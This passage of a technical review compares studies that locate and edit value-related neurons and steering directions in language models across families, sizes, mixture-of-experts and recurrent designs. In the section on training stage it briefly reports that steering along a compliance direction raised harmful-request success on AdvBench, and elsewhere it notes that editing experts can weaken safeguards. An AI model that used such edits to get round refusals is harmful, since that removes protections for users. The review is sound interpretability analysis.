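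Value neurons could likewise track patterns in the language of people who hold a value. In the two larger models, the shared neurons that Han and colleagues located from English responses also raised scores in other languages, so they are probably not tied only to English words. They could still track approval or topic, because translation preserves both.

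## Results across model families and sizes

When researchers report that a method for finding value neurons works on another model, they usually mean that they reran the whole procedure, feeding the new model the same texts, locating a new set of neurons and measuring the effect of editing them. To show that the settings carry over, they would have to keep the same layers, number of neurons and edit strength. The last column of the table lists what each group changed between models. Gains for Han and colleagues are in points on the six-point questionnaire, averaged over ten values and five languages.

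| Study | Models | Unit edited | Main result | Settings changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | Neurons | Value scores of 4.1 to 4.8 out of 5 after strengthening | None reported |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, InternLM3-8B | Neurons | Less support for a value after switching off its neurons | None between models; a larger share of neurons for Chinese |
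| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-13B | Neurons | More answers that favour the target value | Layers; also share and strength for Llama-2-13B |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Neurons | −0.44, +0.72 and +1.44 with shared neurons | Multipliers of 2, 2 and 7 |
| Han and colleagues | The same three, plus Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-32B | Directions | Average gains in six of the seven models | Layers and strength for the first three; not stated for the others |

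The four groups edited neurons in ten models in total. Six have 7 to 9 billion parameters, three have fewer than 2 billion, and the largest, Llama-2-13B, has 13 billion. Most share the same basic design. Gemma-2-9B is the clearest exception, because of its output normalisation. The other models differ mainly in size and training, so they provide little evidence about the effect of architecture.

### ValueLocate from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters

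Su and colleagues used the same scaling factor on all four models. The table shows the judge's scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged over the four higher-order dimensions. The last column gives the same difference for CGVST, the strongest of the three baselines on average.

| Model | After strengthening | After weakening | Difference | Difference with CGVST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 4.44 | 1.72 | 2.72 | 2.33 |
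| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.44 | 2.06 | 2.38 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.38 | 1.89 | 2.49 | 2.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.49 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 2.10 |

ValueLocate had a clear effect on every model. It scored better than the baselines in 28 of the 32 comparisons on the ValueInsight questions (four models, four dimensions and two directions of editing).

The scores don't show whether the effect depends on model size. After strengthening, the four models' averages are within 0.11 points of each other, although the largest model has 18 times as many parameters as the smallest. These averages are also close to the top of the scale, and without the scores from before editing, a model that rose from 3.0 to 4.4 would look the same as one that rose from 4.2 to 4.4. Using the difference between the strengthened and weakened scores avoids part of this problem, but the bottom of the scale, which is 1, also limits how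 large that difference can be. After weakening, self-enhancement scored between 1.18 and 1.31 on all four models.

The large difference for Qwen2-0.5B needs particular caution because a model that small may write poor text after an edit, and a judge that scores relevance could miss this. Su and colleagues report text quality only for Llama-3.1-8B.

CGVST did better than ValueLocate in three of the 32 comparisons, and the two tied in one. The exception that Su and colleagues discuss most is self-enhancement on Gemma-2-9B, where CGVST scored 4.32 after strengthening and ValueLocate scored 4.28. The gap is smaller than the variation they report for either score (0.05 and 0.06). However, CGVST also scored slightly higher on both of the existing sets of value items (4.20 against 4.15 and 4.26 against 4.22), so it may have a real but tiny advantage there.

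Su and colleagues attribute this result to hedonism, which belongs to both self-enhancement and openness to change and could blur the contrast between them. But this overlap exists in every model, and ValueLocate performed best on self-enhancement in the other three. Hedonism also can't explain the self-transcendence result, because that dimension doesn't include it. When the researchers weakened self-transcendence in Qwen2-0.5B, CGVST lowered the score to 2.20 and ValueLocate only to 2.29. These differences are so small that the exceptions may not need an explanation based on value theory.

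In the test with 10 to 50 neurons per dimension, scores rose on all four models, which is some evidence that the same number of neurons works across models. Fifty neurons are about 0.04% of the feed-forward neurons in Qwen2-0.5B but only 0.008% of those in Gemma-2-9B, so the effect doesn't seem to require a fixed share of the network.

The Gemma results also show that output normalisation doesn't prevent ValueLocate from working. This makes sense because ValueLocate selects neurons by their activations, which the network computes before that normalisation. Output normalisation is more likely to interfere with methods that rely on output weights, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues edited neurons in a Gemma model.

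### ValueExploration in four families and two languages

Hu and colleagues chose models of nearly equal size, so their results are useful for comparing families but not sizes. They list the lack of larger models as a limitation. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B learned mainly from English text, while Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B are stronger in Chinese. In each language, the researchers selected the same share of neurons in all four models.

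Switching off the selected neurons reduced support for the targeted values in every model, but by different amounts. Of the two models trained mainly on English, Mistral-7B showed a larger drop than Llama-3-8B, and the method successfully identified neurons for more of its values. Of the two models with stronger Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B showed a larger drop than InternLM3-8B.

Hu and colleagues suggest that Mistral-7B was more sensitive because it initially supported the values more strongly. That would be expected even if the edit only moved answers towards 50%. If it moved every answer a fifth of the way, a model that started at 90% support would lose 8 points and one that started at 70% would lose 4. But initial support can't explain the other pair, because Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest of the four models and still lost more than InternLM3-8B. Qwen's neurons may have more influence on its answers,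 or the method may have selected them better.

The criterion for successful identification is also lenient. Hu and colleagues count a value as a success if its drop in support is among the four largest of the twelve. If the drops fell at random, about four values per model would succeed. Five successes would therefore be only slightly better than chance, while ten would be strong evidence that the neurons are selective.

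Before any editing, the models' answers varied with language. They supported patriotism more in Chinese than in English, and prosperity and dedication less. Answers from Mistral-7B and InternLM3-8B differed most between the two languages. In English, answers from all four models showed relatively low support for freedom, friendliness and patriotism, and higher support for dedication, prosperity and equality.

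Switching off neurons located from Chinese text reduced support more than switching off those located from English text. Hu and colleagues think Chinese text may provide a stronger signal because the values are Chinese. But they selected a larger share of neurons for Chinese, so the Chinese edits switched off a third more neurons. The two sets were also tested on questions in different languages. Isolating the effect of the language used for locating would require selecting equal numbers of neurons from each language and testing both sets on the same questions.

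### What stayed the same in NeVA

Yang and colleagues developed NeVA mainly on Llama-3-8B, then tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-13B. In both models, it raised the rate of answers favouring the target value, and the improvements were statistically significant in two-sided t-tests. Fluency remained high. The main finding therefore holds across three models from two families. The detailed leakage analysis covers only Llama-3-8B, so it is less certain that NeVA limits side effects equally well in the other two.

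Qwen2.5-7B required the fewest changes to the settings. Only the layers changed, but the number of neurons still differed from that in Llama-3-8B because Qwen2.5-7B has wider feed-forward layers. The usual 3% is about 570 neurons per layer instead of 430, or roughly 9,100 instead of 6,900 over 16 layers. In Llama-2-13B, the researchers edited 20 layers, where 3% or 4% is about 8,300 or 11,100 neurons.

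Llama-2-13B needed a slightly higher strength, possibly because of its size, but it also belongs to an earlier generation than Llama-3-8B and was trained differently. Separating the two explanations would require testing models of several sizes from the same generation.

Among the steering baselines, a setting that specifies the desired result seems to transfer between models better than one that specifies how strongly to steer. For CAA, the best steering multiple for hedonism was 0.05 in Llama-3-8B, 0.10 in Llama-2-13B and 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B. ConVA instead uses a threshold for the probe's output, and Yang and colleagues list the same threshold for all three models on every value. However, ConVA's effect on the answers was uneven across values.

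### The same strength on three models

Han and colleagues used different multipliers for their neuron edits, so we can't tell from the results whether one multiplier would suit all three models. Their steering results come closer to testing a single setting across models, because they report a strength of 4 for each. They measured the effect of steering with the six-point questionnaire and with free-form answers to the same items, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The table gives the average change over five languages, first with the intrinsic direction and then with the prompted one.

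| Model | Questionnaire | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.42 / −0.82 | +0.14 / −0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.70 / +0.27 | +0.86 / +0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.74 / +2.21 | +0.98 / +1.04 |

On the questionnaire, steering with the prompted direction at the same strength produced a gain about eight times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama-3.1-8B, although the models are similar in size. In the free-form answers, the two models were almost equal. Much of the apparent difference between the families therefore seems to come from how steering affects their use of a rating scale.

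The choice of strength also depends on the test format. When Han and colleagues lowered the strength for Llama-3.1-8B from 4 to 2, the questionnaire gain with the prompted direction rose from 0.27 to 1.40, while the free-form gain fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.83. Tuning on the questionnaire would therefore lead to a strength of 2, while tuning on free-form answers might lead to 4. A study that compares models should tune and test each model with more than one format.

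Qwen2.5-1.5B did poorly in both formats, but the questionnaire scores overstate the problem. At a strength of 2, the intrinsic direction lowered its questionnaire average by 0.25 points but raised its free-form average by 0.22. Much of the questionnaire loss came from Korean, where the score fell by 1.61 points. Scaling the shared neurons lowered the Korean score by 1.59, and scaling either group of unique neurons lowered it by 1.40 to 1.58. Since such different edits had nearly the same effect, they probably disrupted the model's ability to answer the Korean questionnaire, regardless of any effect on its values.

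Scaling the shared neurons also lowered the Chinese, Spanish and French scores by about 0.3 each, so the neuron result isn't a success even without Korean.

### Does the effect change with size?

The four additional models extend the evidence to models with up to 32 billion parameters, but only for directions. The next table lists all seven models by family, again with the average questionnaire gain over five languages.

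| Model | Intrinsic direction | Prompted direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.25 | −0.18 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.74 | +2.21 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.66 | +1.07 | Not stated |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.77 | +0.87 | Not stated |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.12 | +1.20 | Not stated |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.10 | +1.40 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.90 | +1.81 | Not stated |

The gain does not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rises from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, then falls at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, the larger model has the larger gain. The lower figure for Qwen2.5-32B could mean that larger models are harder to steer, but it could equally mean that Han and colleagues steered this model less strongly or at a less suitable layer.

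Another proposed explanation is that a model that already expresses a value strongly has less room to improve. Across models and values, the unedited score correlated at −0.66 with the gain from the intrinsic direction and at −0.74 with the gain from the prompted one. Some of this correlation is arithmetical, because the gain is the steered score minus the unedited score. If chance makes an unedited score 0.3 points too high, the gain comes out 0.3 points too low. This would produce a negative correlation even on a scale with no upper limit.

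Where the unedited score is known, the gain can be measured as a share of the largest possible gain. In a separate test at a strength of 5, the intrinsic direction raised Qwen2.5-7B from 2.92 to 5.35 out of a maximum of 6, or 79% of the possible gain. It raised Llama-3.1-8B from 3.26 to 4.68, or 52%. Different starting scores therefore explain only a small part of the gap between these two models. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-32B would show whether its smaller gain reflects a higher starting score.

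For neurons, the evidence on model size is more limited, and it conflicts. Su and colleagues found the largest difference in a model with half a billion parameters, while Han and colleagues found almost no useful effect in one with 1.5 billion. Their methods differ in nearly every respect, including how they select neurons, edit them and score the result. The most likely explanation is that the judge in Su's ValueLocate tests rewarded value-related text that the small model could produce, whereas Han's questionnaire required the model to apply a rating scale consistently in five languages. Running both edits on the same small model, with scores from the unedited model and a check of text quality, would resolve much of the conflict.

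None of the four groups edited neurons in models above 13 billion parameters. A larger model has more layers and more neurons per layer, so a value could depend on more neurons, or each neuron could have a narrower role. An edit would need more neurons in the first case and fewer in the second, and results for directions can't show which is correct.

Models of the same size can also differ in training stage. Han and colleagues steered the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, with the part of the prompted direction linked to compliance. On AdvBench, a steering strength of 4 raised the success rate of harmful requests from 89% to 97%, and a strength of −4 lowered it to 74%. That direction can therefore exist without instruction tuning. This result concerns compliance rather than a particular value, so it doesn't show that value neurons located in a base model would work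 in the tuned version.

### Similar geometry with different neurons

Directions for different values are arranged similarly in several models. In Qwen2.5-7B, Han and colleagues reduced the shared axes for the ten values to two dimensions, which kept 72.5% of the variation between them. Values from the same higher-order dimension clustered together. After rotation and scaling, the arrangement matched the four-part structure of Schwartz's circle with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7 (1 would be a perfect match). Four other models show a similar layout, with universalism near benevolence and conservation opposite openness to change.

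Evidence about morality covers a wider range of model sizes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* includes 14 models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But it examines directions and sparse features, so it provides evidence about how models represent moral concerns, not about which neurons produce those representations.

Two models can have exactly the same geometry and different neurons. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the direction for security is (1, 0), and the direction for conformity is (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity between the directions is 0.8 in both models. The models differ only in the output weight vectors of their two neurons, which all have a length of 1:

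| Neuron | Output weight vector | Overlap with security | Overlap with conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Model A, neuron 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model B, neuron 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Model B, neuron 2 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71 | 0.14 |

In model A, neuron 1 is a natural choice for editing security. In model B, the security direction is equally close to both neurons. Editing neuron 1 in model B would raise conformity more than security, while editing neuron 2 would barely affect conformity. An experimenter couldn't predict any of this from the two values' similarity of 0.8 alone.

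Neuron numbers don't correspond between separately trained models. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect neuron 1,000 in one model to have the same function as neuron 1,000 in another. Even if a neuron had an exact counterpart in another model, researchers would have to search for it.

Similar geometry across models suggests that researchers can estimate directions for the same ten values in a new model and expect roughly the same relations between them. It may also help them predict likely side effects. But they have to locate the neurons again, and the amount of leakage can differ even when these relations are the same.

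### How far up the network the neurons lie

Models have different numbers of layers, so to make depths comparable, the next table shows each layer number divided by the model's total number of layers.

| Evidence | Model | Layers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ValueLocate neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | Around 15 of 32 | 47% |
| NeVA's edited range | Llama-3-8B | 11 to 26 of 32 | 34% to 81% |
| NeVA's edited range | Qwen2.5-7B | 9 to 24 of 28 | 32% to 86% |
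| NeVA's edited range | Llama-2-13B | 11 to 30 of 40 | 28% to 75% |
| Most common best steering layer | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Most common best steering layer | Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Best steering layers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 to 27 of 28 | No clear pattern |

Every row except the last mentions the middle of the network, but the rows measure different things. Only ValueLocate counts how many neurons pass a test in each layer. NeVA selects the same share of neurons in every layer it edits, so its neurons are spread evenly across those layers by design. The best steering layer is the one where adding a direction changes the answers most, but the neurons that produce that direction may be in other layers.

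Han and colleagues also describe individual neurons. Most of the highly ranked ones for Llama-3.1-8B lie in layers 8 to 14, slightly earlier than the peak that Su and colleagues found in the same model. This order is plausible because neurons have to write to the residual stream before a later layer can read the result, but the gap may only reflect the two groups' very different criteria for selecting neurons.

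Su and colleagues also found similar depth patterns for all four value dimensions in their other three models. As in Llama-3.1-8B, these patterns could reflect either a common stage for processing values or a stage for taking on a character.

Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, so their layers can be compared directly. In the 7B model, layer 14 was best for nine of the ten prompted directions, and layer 15 was best for the other. In the 1.5B model, the best layers for the prompted directions ranged from 1 for conformity to 27 for self-direction. Steering had little reliable effect on the 1.5B model, and when the true differences between layers are small, which layer scores highest is largely random.

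For a new model of similar design, it is reasonable to start searching at 40% to 50% of the model's depth. In Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, that is layers 26 to 32. Researchers should then test layers on either side and repeat the comparison with different questions, because if the best layer changes with the set of questions, the result is probably due to noise.

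## Mixture-of-experts models and models that are not standard transformers

The ten models in which researchers have edited value neurons are all dense, meaning that every neuron in a feed-forward layer helps process every token. Many large open-weight models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which leaves most neurons unused for any one token. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) lists several. Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 for each token, and GPT-OSS-120B runs 4 of 128. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs 8 of 256, plus one shared expert that runs for every token.

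No published study seems to have located or edited value-related neurons inside experts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* includes one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but steers it along directions in the residual stream. The evidence on experts themselves comes from research on morality, user preferences, topics and facts.

### The neuron sum with a router

An expert is a small feed-forward layer, usually a gated one. Before any expert runs, a router multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to give each expert a score. The model runs the experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into positive weights, and adds up the weighted outputs. If $S(x)$ is the set of experts that run and $\pi_e$ the router weight of expert $e$, the layer's output is

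$$F(x) = \sum_{e \in S(x)} \pi_e(x) \sum_k a_{e,k}\, o_{e,k}$$

where $a_{e,k}$ and $o_{e,k}$ are the activation and output weight vector of neuron $k$ in that expert. A neuron in an expert that doesn't run contributes nothing.

The router weight can matter as much as the activation. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) reports that the top-ranked expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B typically has a weight of about 0.42. A neuron in that expert with an activation of 2 therefore adds 0.84 times its output weight vector. If eight experts shared the weight equally, the same neuron would add 0.25 times that vector.

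These models also have many more neurons per layer. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 65,536 neurons in each layer, divided among 64 experts of 1,024, and runs eight experts per token. NeVA's usual 3% would be about 1,970 neurons per layer. If the router used all experts equally, only about 246 of those neurons would be in experts that run for a given token.

### How routing distorts activation scores

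Suppose a layer runs 8 of its 128 experts for each token and uses them all equally often. Each expert processes 6.25% of the tokens, so a neuron that is active on half of its expert's tokens is active on 3.1% of all tokens. If a value prompt doubles the use of that expert, the neuron becomes active on 6.25% of all tokens. This increase passes a cut-off of 3 percentage points, although the neuron is still active on half of its expert's tokens.

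Let $u$ be the share of tokens that the expert processes and $c$ the neuron's activation frequency on those tokens, with + for the value and − for its reversal. The difference in overall frequency splits exactly into two parts:

$$u^+c^+ - u^-c^- = (u^+ - u^-)\,\frac{c^+ + c^-}{2} + (c^+ - c^-)\,\frac{u^+ + u^-}{2}$$

The first part comes from routing and the second from the neuron. In the example, the first is 3.1 points and the second is zero. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the expert's use stays at 6.25% but the neuron goes from activating on 40% of the expert's tokens to 60%, the overall difference is only 1.25 points, and the cut-off excludes a neuron whose behaviour has changed a lot.

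ValueLocate counts prompts rather than tokens. This helps when the router uses experts evenly, because almost every expert will run at least once in a long prompt, but it doesn't help with experts that have narrow roles. For example, an expert might run in 30% of the prompts for a value and 20% of the prompts for its reversal. If a neuron's summed activation is positive in half of the prompts where the expert runs, $\delta$ is 5 percentage points, and ValueLocate will count every such neuron in that expert as supporting the value.

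The entropy score in ValueExploration could select nearly all the neurons in some experts. If an expert processes 12% of the tokens in texts about the rule of law and 1% in texts about each of the other eleven values, a neuron in that expert that is active on half of the tokens it receives, regardless of the value, gets an entropy of 1.84. A neuron in a dense model that really is selective could get the same score.

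The severity of this problem depends on how much routing changes with the value. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that routing depends more on the subject of a request than on how the model responds. Adding a prefix that made the model decline changed the distribution over experts only slightly, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (zero for identical distributions) of 0.035 for coding requests and 0.010 for translation. Switching between coding and translation changed it far more. Routing should therefore distort comparisons less when both sides share a topic, as in ConVA's text pairs. ValueExploration is more at risk of this distortion because it compares values through different dilemmas.

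*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared how OLMoE-1B-7B routes moral and neutral sentences. The largest difference in any expert's average routing probability was 1.8 percentage points. The paper calls this negligible, but the average probability across the 64 experts is only 1.6%, so a difference of 1.8 points could more than double the probability for an average expert. The study also gave the router one averaged vector per text, while the router normally handles each token separately.

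### Are there moral experts?

In a study by Reblitz-Richardson, moral content seemed to be spread across nearly all experts, which suggests that researchers cannot limit their search for value neurons to a few of them. The study used 240 pairs of sentences, each with one moral and one neutral sentence, such as offering shelter to someone stranded in a storm and giving directions to someone lost in a new city. It trained a separate probe on the output of each expert in each layer. Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 were more than 75% accurate, and in the best layer every probe was at least 84% accurate.

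This rules out a sparse set of experts that alone carry moral information, but it gives little evidence of which experts use it. Reblitz-Richardson bypassed the router and gave every expert the same input, from which a probe could already recover the moral content. An expert can preserve that information without contributing to it. Each probe also had 2,048 coordinates and only 384 training texts. Average accuracy in the best layer was already 92% at the earliest available checkpoint, after about 0.4% of training, so high accuracy doesn't require much specialisation.

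Individual neurons may be more selective. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained probes for 58 concepts in 12 models, allowing each probe to use only a few neurons. With a single neuron, probes on experts were usually more accurate than probes on dense layers. Probes on OLMoE-1B-7B were more accurate than those on a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same developer, although OLMoE-1B-7B uses about a seventh as many parameters per token. The difference between experts and dense layers was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts.

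This is encouraging for neuron editing, since editing a neuron with fewer unrelated roles should cause fewer side effects. However, the concepts tested were parts of speech, LaTeX, code and kinds of text, not values. Herbst and colleagues also reported the best result for each concept, and a model with 1,024 combinations of expert and layer has many more chances of a high score than one with a few dozen dense layers.

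In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) repeated the comparison for 20 user preferences, such as a formal or casual style, and again found an advantage for experts. They then fine-tuned three models to follow users' preferences and trained a sparse dictionary of features on each model's internal vectors from before and after fine-tuning. Fewer than 0.25% of the features belonged almost entirely to the fine-tuned version. They linked a feature to experts by comparing how often the router chose each expert on tokens where the feature was active and on tokens where it wasn't. Boosting the linked experts made the original model behave more like the fine-tuned one.

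In OLMoE and Qwen3, 85% and 82% of the features were active mainly on the system message that stated the preference, not on the response. In Mixtral, by contrast, 41% were active mainly on the response. In research on values, role-play prompts could therefore select experts that respond to the description of a character, just as they can select neurons that do.

### Adapting the scores

The simplest correction is to measure a neuron only on tokens that the router sends to its expert, as Herbst and colleagues did for their probes. This removes the direct effect of how often the expert runs, but the router may still send different kinds of tokens to the expert under the value and its reversal. Comparing the neuron on the same words in both conditions would reduce that problem.

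Counting only these tokens also requires more text. Suppose the texts for each condition contain 3,000 tokens. If each token is routed to 8 of 128 experts and the experts are used evenly, each expert receives about 190 tokens per condition. For a neuron active on half of its tokens, the difference between conditions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, even if the tokens are independent. A 3-point cut-off would mostly select noise. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 80,000 tokens per condition.

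Experts need their own score, since a change in routing may be part of how the model expresses a value. The difference in use, $u^+ - u^-$, is a natural starting point, but an expert can run without contributing much. Herbst and colleagues therefore measured an expert's activity as its router weight times the length of its output vector. For values, one could replace the length with the output's overlap with the value direction. An earlier paper, *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), started from neurons instead. It found the 100 most important neurons for each type of knowledge, counted how many belonged to each expert, and then blocked experts to test their importance.

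The contribution score for dense models needs only one change, which is to include the router weight:

$$c_{e,k} = \left(\overline{(\pi_e\, a_{e,k})}^{+} - \overline{(\pi_e\, a_{e,k})}^{-}\right)\frac{o_{e,k}\cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The averages cover all tokens, counting zero where the expert didn't run, so the score includes the effect of routing. If a neuron has a high total score but shows no change on the tokens its expert processes, that is a reason to examine the router.

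NeVA ranks neurons using only their output weight vectors, so the ranking doesn't depend on routing, but the effect of its edit does. One neuron's push towards the value becomes $\beta\,\pi_e\,|a|\,|q|$, which shrinks with the router weight $\pi_e$ and disappears when the expert doesn't run. Ranking by cosine similarity alone could therefore select mostly neurons from experts that rarely run when the model gives advice.

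### Editing neurons inside an expert

Editing neurons doesn't change the routing in the same layer, because the router has already processed the layer's input, but later routers receive the edited stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that changing an activation may change which experts run in later layers, which makes the activation's effect hard to separate from that of the new routing. Researchers could measure both effects by running the edited model twice, once normally and once with the expert choices and router weights from the unedited model.

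The strength of an edit may also need retuning. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMoE's feed-forward output varied 74 times less on average than that of OLMo-2 1B, a dense model from the same developer. Random noise also disrupted moral content in OLMoE's residual stream more easily, by a factor of 4.2 (a figure caption gives 5.1). If an edit multiplies activations by the same factor in both models, its absolute effect on the residual stream could be far smaller in OLMoE.

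Reblitz-Richardson attributes the smaller output to the averaging of experts, but averaging probably explains only part of it. Averaging eight outputs of equal length that point in unrelated directions gives a vector about 2.8 times shorter than each output. Athmaram and colleagues report that OLMoE's router weights sum to only about 0.4, which would raise the factor to about 7. OLMo 2 also normalises its feed-forward output before adding it to the stream. If the study measured the output before that step, the output's size is a poor guide to its influence. As with Gemma 2, comparing edits by how far they move the stream is safer than comparing them by their multipliers.

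### Editing the router

A router edit changes which experts run without changing the neurons inside them. Athmaram and colleagues added a fixed amount to the router score of one expert in each of several middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, they chose the expert that most often ranked first for words from a topic, such as "prayer" and "scripture". As a control, they raised the score of a random expert in each layer by the same amount.

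Promoting selected experts worked very well for changing the format of text. In program code, the model normally wrote a data type after a colon. When the researchers promoted the experts that process colons in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for random experts.

The effects of the edit varied by topic. An edit using experts chosen from Chinese religious words made English religious words seven times as likely as they were under the random control, but their total probability was still below 1%. An edit towards money raised the probability of money words without making them more frequent in the generated text. A router edit for security could likewise make "safety" slightly more probable at every step without changing the advice.

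Athmaram and colleagues suggest that promoting experts works for formats because formats reinforce themselves, since a model that has written one digit is more likely to write another. Promoting the experts for only the first four tokens still raised the share of digits to 60%. Values might partly reinforce themselves too, since a model that begins with a firm recommendation tends to keep defending it. Applying the edit only during the first sentence of an answer would test this.

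Of nine topics, only religion and money responded strongly. The side effects resemble value leakage. For example, promoting the experts for nature made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. Part of the difficulty is that a router edit affects far more than one expert, since the weights of the chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B always add up to one. Athmaram and colleagues' edit raised one expert's weight from a typical 0.42 to 0.96, which cuts the combined weight of the other seven from 0.58 to 0.04, almost switching them off. The promoted expert still had an effect when the researchers held its weight near 0.42, but not at a nominal weight of 0.125.

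The same procedure gave very different results in other models. The last column shows the probability of religious words relative to the random control.

| Model | Experts run per token | Topics with their own set of experts (of 6) | Effect for religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6 | 7.1 times |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 6 | 1.3 times |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 4 of 60 | 3 | 3.2 times |
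| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 5 | 0.2 times |

These four models give little support to Athmaram and colleagues' suggestion that steering works better when each topic has its own experts. OLMoE has a separate set of experts for each of the six topics but shows a small effect, while Qwen1.5-MoE has only three separate sets and shows a larger effect. The way a model weights its experts is a more concrete obstacle. OLMoE's weights don't have to add up to one, so the edit raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. When the researchers kept the total at its normal level, the format edit began to work in OLMoE too, raising the share of digits from 4% to 28%.

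Other router edits are less blunt. The method in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) raises the scores of language-linked experts in the middle layers. The increase depends on the strength of the link and the expert's original score, so an expert irrelevant to the current token gets a smaller boost. Retraining a router makes the change permanent. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), Yoon, Wang and colleagues updated only the final layer's router, and this changed two models' results on competition mathematics. Editing experts can also weaken a model's safeguards.

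### Steering without changing the route

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite approach and keep the routing as it was. Adding a value direction to the residual stream can change the router's scores, which sends tokens to experts that the direction wasn't designed for. Their method, RARE, removes the part of the direction that the router can detect. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span everything the router reads, the corrected direction is

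$$d' = d - QQ^{\top}d$$

If the stream has two coordinates and the router depends only on the second, the correction turns a direction of (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, 0), which leaves the router's scores unchanged. The correction usually removes little of a direction. OLMoE's router uses at most 64 of the stream's 2,048 dimensions, so a random direction would lose about 3% of its squared length. A value direction that mostly reflects topic could lose more, since routing follows topic closely. RARE also corrects selected later layers, where the change could otherwise alter the routing indirectly.

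Across six mixture-of-experts models, RARE raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%, while an ordinary steering method reached 42.2%. RARE also estimated the direction in a more elaborate way, so the correction may account for only part of the gain. RARE reached 46.5% with a plain difference of means and 51.5% with a probe's direction. The probe's direction did better on all six models, whereas Han and colleagues found the reverse for values in dense models. Both estimates are therefore worth testing again before applying NeVA to a mixture-of-experts model.

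Preserving the route didn't make edits specific. When Zhang and colleagues used RARE to replace facts, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8% without editing. But the share of related facts the model got right fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. A value edit with the same weakness would change many other values along with the target.

### Recurrent and hybrid models

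Some language models, such as Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV, replace attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that each new token updates. Hybrid models use attention in some layers and recurrence in others.

RWKV has feed-forward layers, so the usual definition of a neuron carries over with small changes. The original Mamba design doesn't have separate ones. Its blocks expand the incoming vector into a larger number of channels, pass each channel through the recurrence, multiply the result by a gate and project it back into the residual stream. The closest counterpart to a neuron is one of these channels:

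$$F_t = \sum_j a_{j,t}\, o_j, \qquad a_{j,t} = y_{j,t}\,\phi(z_{j,t})$$

Here $o_j$ is the channel's fixed output weight vector, $y_{j,t}$ the result of the recurrence at token $t$, $z_{j,t}$ the input to the gate, and $\phi$ the Swish function. NeVA could compare $o_j$ with a value direction in the usual way, but $y_{j,t}$ depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one.

Carrying state from one token to the next affects a channel's activation scores. Suppose the state keeps 90% of its content at each token, and the word "safety" adds 1 to it. Ten tokens later, 0.35 is left. A frequency score may count the channel as active on all of those tokens, including "the" and "of", so it partly measures how long the channel retains content. Recording what each token adds to the state would separate new content from retained content.

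The location of an edit also matters. Doubling $a_{j,t}$ changes what the channel adds to the stream at that token but does not change the state in the same block. Doubling the state has a lasting effect, and doubling it at every token would multiply it by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per token, or by more than 350 after ten tokens. Edits to the state would therefore have to be much weaker than edits to a neuron, or be made only once.

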